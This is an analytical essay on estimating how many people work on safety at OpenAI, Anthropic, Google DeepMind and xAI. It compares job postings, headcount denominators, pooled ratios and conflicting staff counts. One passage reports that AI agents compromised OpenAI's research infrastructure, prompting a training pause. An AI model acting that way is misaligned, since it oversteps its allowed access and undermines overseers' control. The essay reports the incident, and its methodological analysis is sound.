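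*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but the paper does not report safety separately. In a year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A company's workforce can't change that quickly, because most people hired earlier are still there, so the mix of openings was a poor guide to the mix of staff.

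Denain and Hutcheson warn against reading job openings as a headcount. A team with 20 open roles might be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and one advertisement for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI probably had about 700 openings, since they put its 21 chip-design roles at 3% of the total. Around 50 of those openings would then have been in research, and they could have led to 20 new researchers or 200, depending on how many people OpenAI hired per advertisement.

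Sorting by department can also put safety staff in the wrong category. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, groups AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering in a single safety and security category, but puts alignment and interpretability under research. A count of safety openings based on that category would include security engineering jobs and leave out alignment research jobs.

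Counts based on job boards also depend on which vacancies the board chooses to list. 80,000 Hours lists those it considers useful for reducing serious risks, and *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the ones it listed in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. These postings come from many kinds of organisation. They can show which skills employers want, which was the purpose of the analysis, but not how many people were employed on any date.

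In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant advertisements from OpenAI over the previous year and more from Google DeepMind. This is reasonable evidence about where outsiders could apply, but weaker evidence about which team was growing, because companies also hire through personal contacts and move people between teams. 80,000 Hours notes that employers often don't advertise roles for people with many years of experience.

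Job postings can grow much faster than staff numbers. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, announced in autumn 2026 that AI safety vacancies had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If a company with 200 safety staff had 11 vacancies one year and 21 the next, its vacancies would have risen by 91%, but filling all 21 would enlarge the team by about a tenth. The AI safety label is also very broad, ranging from technical researchers to policy specialists. The report's examples include an analyst at Anthropic who enforces child safety rules and a strategist at Google who writes policy for children and families.

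## What share of staff works on safety, and share of which staff?

According to Mentat, Olson counted 373 safety staff among the "11,000+" employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, or about 3.4%. She writes that the people involved might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which is consistent with a number in the hundreds. The exact figures are second-hand, and Mentat describes her counting method as undisclosed and does not give her totals for each company.

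The total of 11,000 looks too low for March. *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* (Palyekar, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI alone had 4,500 employees. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives Anthropic roughly 5,000 in early June, so it probably had around 4,000 in March.

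OpenAI and Anthropic would then account for 8,500 of the 11,000, leaving 2,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI. LinkedIn listed 9,500 people at those two companies in August 2025, but its counts are too high. It listed 6,500 at OpenAI seven months before the Financial Times reported 4,500. Scaling the 9,500 down in the same proportion gives about 6,600, which brings the total for all four companies to about 15,100. Olson's 373 people would be 2.5% of that. She may have used older totals or counted only part of Google DeepMind.

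These are the best totals for each company:

| Company | Date | Total staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | 770 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2024 | 1,700 | Obsolete |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | Palyekar, from the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the filing |
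| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the filing |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025 | 6,500 LinkedIn profiles, probably too many | Schons and colleagues |
| xAI | August 2025 | 3,000 LinkedIn profiles, probably too many | Schons and colleagues |
| Google | 2026 | More than 165,000 | Mentat |

Anthropic's last two totals are the most reliable, because the company reported them to the securities regulator. The Google total is rough, but the ratios below would barely change if it were 20% too low.

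### Four possible denominators

The safety share is the number of safety staff divided by a staff total. Four totals are worth considering, and each gives a share that measures something different.

| Denominator | Question it answers | Who has reason to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | What share of the company's jobs are in safety? | Critics, because it gives the lowest percentage; journalists, because the total is the easiest to find |
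| Technical staff | What share of the engineers and researchers work on safety? | People comparing companies with sales forces of different sizes |
| Research staff | How does the company divide its research? | Safety researchers who want to compare their field with capabilities research |
| People working on frontier models | How many people build the most capable models for each person who works on their safety? | People who fear that safety work is falling behind |

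Investors already use total headcount to judge a company's efficiency. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million, slightly below Nvidia's. But safety staff as a share of all employees depends heavily on how many people a company employs for other work. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, and Mentat notes that Anthropic reached a similar scale with roughly 5,000. A safety team of 300 would be 0.9% of Google's workforce and 6% of Anthropic's, even if it did the same work at both.

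Dividing by technical staff removes most of this problem, so the Future of Life Institute had good reason to ask for that percentage in 2024. But many engineers now effectively work in sales. In a study of job postings published by Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson found that the growth in sales hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic was particularly strong in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. One such role is the forward deployed engineer, who sets up the product for a customer. According to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, OpenAI had 12.5 times as many openings for these engineers as Anthropic, which relied more on conventional salespeople.

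If OpenAI hired 200 forward deployed engineers and Anthropic hired 200 salespeople, both companies would have added the same number of people to win and serve customers, but only OpenAI's safety share of technical staff would fall.

The research total leaves out these engineers, but also anyone who builds classifiers or maintains computing clusters without a research job. It works well for alignment research but badly for product safety.

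The number of people working on frontier models is closest to what Olson and other critics care about. None of the four developers has published it, and it would be hard to count because someone would have to decide whether to include the engineers who run the data centres, the contractors who rate answers and the staff who turn a finished model into an app.

Everyone in the safety count should also be in the total, whichever total an analyst chooses. OpenAI's figure of about 200 probably includes people who write rules for its models or investigate misuse, and some of them may not be technical staff. If 2,700 of the company's 4,500 employees were technical and 30 of the 200 safety staff were not, the safety share of technical staff would be 170 out of 2,700, or 6.3%. Dividing all 200 by 2,700 would give 7.4%, which is too high because it counts 30 people who are not in the total.

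### Google DeepMind or Google?

The choice of total matters most for Google DeepMind, because it is a research division inside a very large company. The table shows Rohin Shah's 30 to 50 people as a share of three totals. The "Machine-learning research staff" total comes from the profile search by Schons and colleagues.

| Denominator | Total | Share if 30 people | Share if 50 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
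| All Google employees | More than 165,000 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Google DeepMind, LinkedIn profiles | 6,500 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind, machine-learning research staff | 237 | 13% | 21% |

The team's share of the smallest total is about 700 times its share of the largest. The percentages are imprecise. All three totals date from at least a year after Shah's August 2024 range, so the shares are too low if his team has grown since then. If LinkedIn's count overstates Google DeepMind's staff as much as OpenAI's, the true total is nearer 4,500 and the share in the middle row should be 0.7% to 1.1%.

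The share in the bottom row is probably too high. Schons and colleagues estimated 237 research staff, with a range of 166 to 414, so a team of 50 would be between 12% and 30% of the total. Some of Shah's colleagues may also be engineers or governance specialists who don't meet the study's definition and so don't belong in that total.

One good argument for using Google's staff is that Google DeepMind leaves most of its selling to its parent company, which distributes Gemini through Search, Android, Cloud and Workspace. Sales and related work made up 6% of Google DeepMind's openings, compared with about 40% at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*. OpenAI's total therefore includes a large sales force, unlike Google DeepMind's. If two companies each had 60 safety staff among 2,000 engineers and researchers, the safety share would be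 3% at the one whose parent does the selling and 2% at the one that also employs 1,000 salespeople.

Google's workforce is still a poor denominator. Most Google employees work on things like advertising, phones and maps, so the ratio would mainly measure how big Google is. A company-wide ratio would also have to include the people on many teams across Google who now do frontier safety work, as well as security staff and the responsibility team that moved to global affairs. Nobody has counted these people. Dividing Shah's team alone by Google's 165,000 employees would leave the rest out of the safety count.

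Comparisons of Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic are better when each company's safety staff is divided by its own technical staff, excluding salespeople. This is still imperfect because Google DeepMind also employs scientists whose work is unrelated to Gemini. The best denominator would be everyone at Google who works on Gemini, but no figure is public.

xAI now raises a similar question, because SpaceX owns it. A total for SpaceX would include people who build rockets, and an all-employee ratio based on it would be close to zero even if xAI rebuilt its safety team.

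### How OpenAI's share fell from 3.9% to 0.9%

Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for AGI safety staff, about 30 at the start of 2024 and about 16 that August, can be combined with the company's staff totals. Thirty people were 3.9% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023. Sixteen were 0.9% of the 1,700 it had in autumn 2024. The share fell by a factor of about four:

(30 ÷ 16) × (1,700 ÷ 770) = 1.9 × 2.2 ≈ 4.1

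The share fell because departures almost halved the group while the company more than doubled in size. The company's growth therefore lowered the share slightly more than the departures did. The table shows what would have happened with only one of the two changes.

| Case | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| Departures only | 16 | 770 | 2.1% |
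| Growth only | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| Autumn 2024, both changes | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Even if no safety staff had left, their share of OpenAI's workforce would have fallen by more than half. A headline that the share had dropped from 3.9% to 0.9% would be arithmetically correct, but most readers would probably think that three-quarters of the safety staff had left.

A more serious problem with the 0.9% is that Kokotajlo's 16 leaves out new AGI safety hires, while the 1,700 includes everyone OpenAI had hired since 2023. A fairer comparison would count only staff who remained from 2023 in both figures. About 6% of the employees in Sherwood News' sample had left by September 2024. If the same was true of all 770 employees from 2023, about 724 remained, and 16 of them is 2.2%. On this basis, the AGI safety share of the 2023 workforce fell by a little under half.

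Obsolete checked four papers that Miles Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who were then at OpenAI still worked there in October 2024. That is a loss of 83%, but the number of original authors who remain will always shrink given enough time, and OpenAI had become far larger in the meantime.

The other fair comparison would include new hires in both counts, but the number of new AGI safety researchers is unknown. Eight would have raised the autumn share to 1.4% (24 out of 1,700). To keep the share at 3.9%, OpenAI would have needed 66 AGI safety staff, so it would have had to hire 50 in less than a year while 14 were leaving. It almost certainly didn't, so the share probably fell, though by less than a factor of four.

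OpenAI's 2026 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. About 200 safety staff out of 4,500 is 4.4%, nearly five times the share in autumn 2024, but the 200 includes people who build guardrails and work on misuse, whom Kokotajlo left out. This broader definition of safety staff could account for the entire apparent recovery.

### What the pooled figure hides

A pooled ratio divides the total safety staff of several companies by their combined workforce, so the largest employers count most. Mentat objects that the 3.4% "flatters the laggards", especially xAI, with its team of two or three.

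The objection is right. Even if xAI had only 1,000 employees, its three safety staff would be 0.3% of them, less than a tenth of the pooled figure. With about 200 safety staff, OpenAI is above the average at 4.4%. It would employ 54% of the 373 safety staff but 41% of the 11,000 employees. Including xAI also pulls the pooled figure below the other three companies' combined share. If xAI had 2,000 of the 11,000 employees, the other three would have 370 safety staff among 9,000 employees, or 4.1%.

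About 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, and the total doesn't show how many work at each. If 130 were at Anthropic, they would be about 3% of its roughly 4,000 employees that month, and if only 70 were, they would be less than 2%, but the pooled ratio is 3.4% in both cases.

A pooled ratio can also change when no company has changed its priorities. If one company has 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees (5%) and another has 10 among 1,000 (1%), their pooled share is 3.7%. If the second company then grows to 4,000 employees and keeps 1% of them on safety, it has 40 safety staff. The pooled share falls to 2.3% (140 of 6,000), even though neither company's share has changed and the total number of safety staff has risen.

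### OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees

The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 21 March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. The plan is fairly well sourced, but it does not establish OpenAI's current headcount.

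If OpenAI grew to 8,000 employees and kept the same 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To hold the share steady, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, so roughly one in every 22 new employees would have to work on safety. The same growth would lower Olson's pooled figure from 3.4% to 2.6% if safety headcount stayed the same at all four companies.

Most of the new hires were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Republic World. The list doesn't include safety, but some of the research hires could be alignment researchers. Hiring 1,000 salespeople lowers safety researchers' share of all employees but not their share of technical staff. Hiring 1,000 engineers for other work lowers both.

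With growth on this scale, the dates of the figures also matter. Zico Kolter gave his figure of 200 in May, two months after the figure of 4,500. If OpenAI had been hiring at an even pace towards 8,000, it would have had about 5,200 employees by mid-May, and the share would have been 3.9% instead of 4.4%.

The problem is worse at Anthropic. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the company had 40 technical safety staff. It probably had about 2,000 employees then, judging by LinkedIn and its growth since 2024, which puts the safety share at about 2%. Dividing the same 40 by the 5,300 employees of September 2026 gives 0.8%, but this share is lower only because the safety count is a year older than the total.

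### Does a falling share mean less safety?

For alignment research, the number of people probably matters more than their share of staff. If 50 researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the method works equally well whether the company employs 500 salespeople or 5,000. An alignment team that grows from 50 to 80 while the company triples in size can do more research, although its share of staff has almost halved.

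The share is more informative when other employees create work for the safety team. More engineers can train more models and release more products, all of which need testing. If the number of launches doubles and the number of testers stays the same, each launch gets half as much testing time. The share is also useful to critics who worry about a race between developers, because it shows whether safety staffing is keeping up with the rest of the company.

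Product safety depends at least as much on how many people use the models, which can grow much faster than staff. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. If 5% of staff had worked on safety throughout, annual revenue per safety employee would have risen from $28 million to $132 million. Revenue is only a rough guide to misuse, but the two are connected. According to Fried, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service.

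A share of staff is also different from a share of spending. Olson compares investment in safety roles with the money that goes into making models more powerful, much of which pays for computers. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If 3.4% of its staff worked on safety at average pay, they would have cost about $107 million, or 0.9% of its combined spending on personnel, computing and infrastructure.

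That calculation leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use, which could change the result completely. Superalignment's 20 or so members made up 3% to 5% of OpenAI's staff in mid-2023, when the company had between 375 and 770 employees. If the team had received the promised 20% of computing power, its share of staff would have greatly understated its share of resources.

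## Why do estimates for the same company differ so much?

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff range from about 15 to about 200, mostly because people disagree about whom to include and partly because the company has grown.

| Figure | Date | Who counted | Unit | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 16 | August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee | People | AGI safety, without new hires |
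| 15 | September 2025 | Stephen McAleese, an outsider | FTEs, technical staff only | AGI safety, frontier safety and some product safety |
| About 200 | March and May 2026 | Parmy Olson, according to Mentat; Zico Kolter, a board member, gave the same number in court | People | Product safety and everything narrower, probably with model policy and investigations |

### Reconciling the three figures

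The dates explain part of the gap. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in autumn 2024 and about 4,500 in March 2026, the latter figure from the Financial Times via Fortune (2026). If Kokotajlo's group had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 16 members to 42, still far short of 200. The date matters even less for McAleese's count, which came only six months before Olson's. At OpenAI's average growth rate over the period, his count of 15 would have risen to about 21.

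Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) instead of people explains almost none of the difference. If 200 people supplied only 15 FTEs, each would spend 7.5% of their time on safety, or three hours of a 40-hour week. People who spend so little time on it would not normally be called safety staff, and Mentat describes Olson's 373 as people who work on safety full-time. The teams McAleese counted work only on safety, so his FTE figures are close to headcounts.

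How broadly each estimate defines safety research can account for most of the difference. By Jan Leike's estimates in 2023, the people aligning OpenAI's existing models probably outnumbered Superalignment by at least five to one. Multiplying 42 by five gives 210, close to Kolter's figure. The match is partly luck, because Leike thought the ratio might be much higher and was not trying to count safety staff. Still, two people could give figures as far apart as 42 and 200 without either being wrong.

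Some jobs fall on both sides of the boundary. According to Stan, Johannes Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Kolter's list of groups would include him, but a count of AGI safety researchers might not. Sorting by type of research doesn't help much either, since Goldman notes that AGI safety researchers developed some of the best ways to control today's models.

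McAleese's count was also narrower than Kolter's in one respect, because it included only technical staff. He lists another 10 people at OpenAI under governance, which would bring his total to 25.

The remaining explanation is error. Kokotajlo's 16 is approximate, but it fits the departures the press named. McAleese's 15 is more doubtful. He told a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he had found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites to make his estimates. This method works better for a small nonprofit with a staff page than for OpenAI. Kokotajlo also told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, anyone who relied on published papers would have missed more people at OpenAI than at a company that published freely.

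McAleese apparently missed some of the staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If he missed the same share at OpenAI, his estimate of 15 should have been 27, still far below 200.

The estimates of 15 and 16 do not confirm each other. McAleese counted a year later, used a wider boundary and did not exclude new hires, so his figure should have been clearly higher. Either the group had shrunk or, more likely, he missed people.

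The three figures can therefore be reconciled without assuming a large error. If Kokotajlo's group grew as fast as the company and had 42 members by March 2026, the wider boundary has to explain a nearly fivefold difference. If the group did not grow, the boundary has to explain a more than twelvefold difference. The boundary is the largest cause of the difference in both cases.

### Old counts divided by new totals

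A table on a public wiki gives OpenAI's safety share as less than 1%, based on Kokotajlo's count of 16 and the company's 2025 total of about 4,400 employees. That works out to 0.36%, whereas the autumn 2024 total of 1,700 would give 0.94%. Both figures are less than 1%, so the mistake of using the later total is easy to miss, but it lowers the share by a factor of 2.6.

If the wiki's share is supposed to describe 2025, the size of the error depends only on what happened to the safety group. The wiki divides the 2024 group by 4,400, and the correct calculation divides the 2025 group by the same 4,400. The total cancels out:

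wiki's share ÷ true share = 16 ÷ AGI safety staff in 2025

Dividing the August 2024 safety count by a newer company total will nearly always understate the share, because a growing company usually adds people to most of its teams. It overstates the share only if the safety group has shrunk since then, which is possible at a company that closes safety teams, as OpenAI did in October 2024. The table shows the effect for four invented group sizes.

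| AGI safety staff in 2025 | True share of 4,400 | Error in the wiki's 0.36% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.27% | A third too high |
| 16 | 0.36% | None |
| 30 | 0.68% | About half the true share |
| 60 | 1.36% | About a quarter of the true share |

The claim of "less than 1%" would be true for any group of up to 43 people. It may well be right for AGI safety, but a count from 2024 can't establish that.

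An outdated employee total causes the opposite error. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500 in March 2026, when it was probably around 4,000. A safety team of 100 would be 6.7% of the smaller total and 2.5% of the larger one.

### How errors spread

Details tend to disappear when people repeat a number. Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and called her figure a rough estimate. Intelligibberish wrote "They'd all fit. Easily" and applied the claim to everyone in the industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Mentat, Olson had counted staff at four companies. McAleese estimated that more than 500 technical safety researchers worked outside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, and that another 500 people worked on policy,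 governance and advocacy, which together is more people than any airliner could carry. Olson's opening sentence probably contributed to the misunderstanding, because it does not limit the claim to particular companies.

Confusing two teams can distort an estimate more than dropping a qualification. Intelligibberish compares the seven employees of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team with the company's 4,500 staff. A Gizmodo timeline from July 2026 says that the team "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment, though its writer admits that some details may be missing. A reader who combined these two sources would conclude that OpenAI's main effort on AGI safety had shrunk from about 25 people to seven, even though the two teams did different work.

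One count can also look like several when it is repeated. Fortune, Tech.co and the wiki all repeat Kokotajlo's count of 16. OpenAI's 200 may also be a single count, if Olson and Kolter both got it from the company. Agreement is much better evidence when the sources had separate access to the facts, as with xAI, where former employees and the company's own survey answer both put the AI safety team at about three.

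Some copied errors are harmless. The last row of McAleese's table of technical organisations gives a total of 645, but the entries add up to 629, which is also the figure in his summary. Anyone who copied the last row would overstate the headcount by less than 3%.

### What the sources' incentives can explain

Companies benefit when safety researchers are counted broadly, while their critics benefit from a narrower count. The OpenAI figures fit this pattern. Kokotajlo was campaigning on AI safety when he gave the low number, and Kolter gave the high one at a trial in which OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams was an issue.

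Each man's job could explain where he drew the boundary, without any bad motive. Kokotajlo had worked on governance among people who thought about AGI, so he naturally counted them. A board member is responsible for the whole company, so he would naturally list all its safety groups.

Opinions about AI's risks also affect the estimates. Goldman reports that AI researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun consider the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped and think AGI is decades away. Someone who agreed with them would regard the people who stop a chatbot from writing malware as the more important safety staff, and might count them even with no wish to make OpenAI look good.

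A source's incentive to report a high or low number is a reason to check how it counted rather than to adjust the number. The incentive is most likely to affect which staff the source counts as safety researchers, and sources seldom state this. A press officer can add 80 investigators to a safety count without saying anything false, but would have to lie to add 80 employees who don't exist.

Figures deserve more trust when they go against the interests of the people who give them, as xAI's embarrassingly small survey answer did. McAleese's field total also went against the incentive to make AI safety look short of people. He reported 604 technical FTEs in 2025, more than the 484 his old model had predicted. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that its entry of 25 was too high because only about a quarter of its work was relevant, and McAleese offered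 to reduce it.

Access to information affects estimates at least as much as motive does, so a well-meaning outsider can easily be less accurate than a biased insider. Former employees and team leads are usually the best sources on their own teams, but Kokotajlo knew much less about the people building ChatGPT's guardrails, and Rohin Shah was guessing when he compared Anthropic's safety team with his own.

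### When safety work moves into product teams

Suppose a company has a safety team of 30 and moves 20 of them into the groups that build its products. Its safety headcount falls to 10 under the primary-team rule but stays at 30 if the company counts everyone who does some safety work.

Neither headcount depends on how much time the 20 still spend on safety. If they spend 80% of their time on it, the company has 26 FTEs of safety work, including the 10 who stayed. If product deadlines reduce that to 20%, it has 14.

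A company that moves its staff in this way will usually say that safety work has spread. Some of the best evidence that this happens comes from Google. Shah and Farquhar write that frontier safety now involves many teams across the company, and that their own team has worked with Google's security staff to add monitoring to the AI agents Google uses internally. Their interpretability researchers have helped build protections against misuse in Google's products. Google has also kept its central AGI safety team and continued to recruit for it, so the work seems to have spread without the company losing its specialists.

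Some safety work at OpenAI also seems to happen outside its safety teams, where a safety headcount would miss it. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has "moved safety work deeper into the model lifecycle" and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. Over roughly that period, most of the computing power for one type of experiment on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Many of the people who changed their systems to meet the new restrictions were presumably outside the safety teams.

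Critics say that having no dedicated team has drawbacks. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, argues that after the company divided responsibility by subject, "no single team now holds the whole picture". A biologist and a security engineer could each do their own job well while nobody considers how biological and security risks might combine. Safety staff in a product group may also report to a manager whose main goal is to launch on time. If the person who created a safeguard leaves, the group may replace them with someone who builds features.

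The evidence for Google supports the first reading better than the second. At OpenAI, the people responsible for Preparedness work report to the company's head of safety, so a count of safety staff would probably still include them. The critics' objection is about coordination, so headcount is probably the wrong thing to argue about there. To choose between the readings at any company, an outsider would need to know how the people who moved spend their time, who replaces them when they leave, and whether they can delay a launch.

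### Equal headcounts, unequal work

AI agents now do part of the research at OpenAI, so two safety teams of 30 may do very different amounts of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much its researchers use them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, that answer means six people with agents would be worth about as much to that respondent as ten without.

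Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, and the hours that agents run are a poor measure of the quality of their work. OpenAI's September post also uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including some who manage projects, and gives no separate figures for safety staff. But a safety team in late 2026 can probably do more than a team of the same size could in 2024. The people who make models more powerful have the same tools, so safety work isn't necessarily catching up.

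### Which comparisons the figures support

In the table, "good" means the comparison would probably hold despite any likely error in the figures. "Fair" means it is probably right but depends on one person's account or on rough estimates, and "poor" means the figures don't support it.

| Comparison | Support | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's AI safety team in 2025 was about a tenth the size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety group, or smaller | Good | Two or three people against 30 to 50; moderate errors would not close the gap |
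| AGI safety staff are less than 5% of all employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Good | Even OpenAI's wide count of 200 is only 4.4% of its staff, and Google DeepMind's share is probably much lower |
| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by about 90% from the end of 2022 to August 2024 | Fair | Shah measured growth within one boundary, but nobody else has checked it |
| About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff at the start of 2024 left during the year | Fair | Kokotajlo's account fits the named departures, but new hires are unknown |
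| Anthropic had more technical safety staff than OpenAI in 2025 (40 against 15) | Fair at best | McAleese used one definition for both, but his counts were guesses and probably missed people |
| OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 in 2024 to 200 in 2026 | Poor | The later figure includes kinds of work that the earlier one left out |
| OpenAI's AGI safety share was 0.36% in 2025 | Poor | The safety count is about a year older than the total |
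| Z.ai's safety staff fell from 50 in 2024 to little more than ten in 2026 | Poor | Its answers cover different teams |
| OpenAI has at least four times as many safety staff as Google DeepMind (200 against 30 to 50) | Poor | OpenAI's figure includes product safety, and Google DeepMind's mostly leaves it out |
| Any ranking of all the developers by safety headcount | Poor | Their figures use different boundaries and dates, and several companies have no figure |
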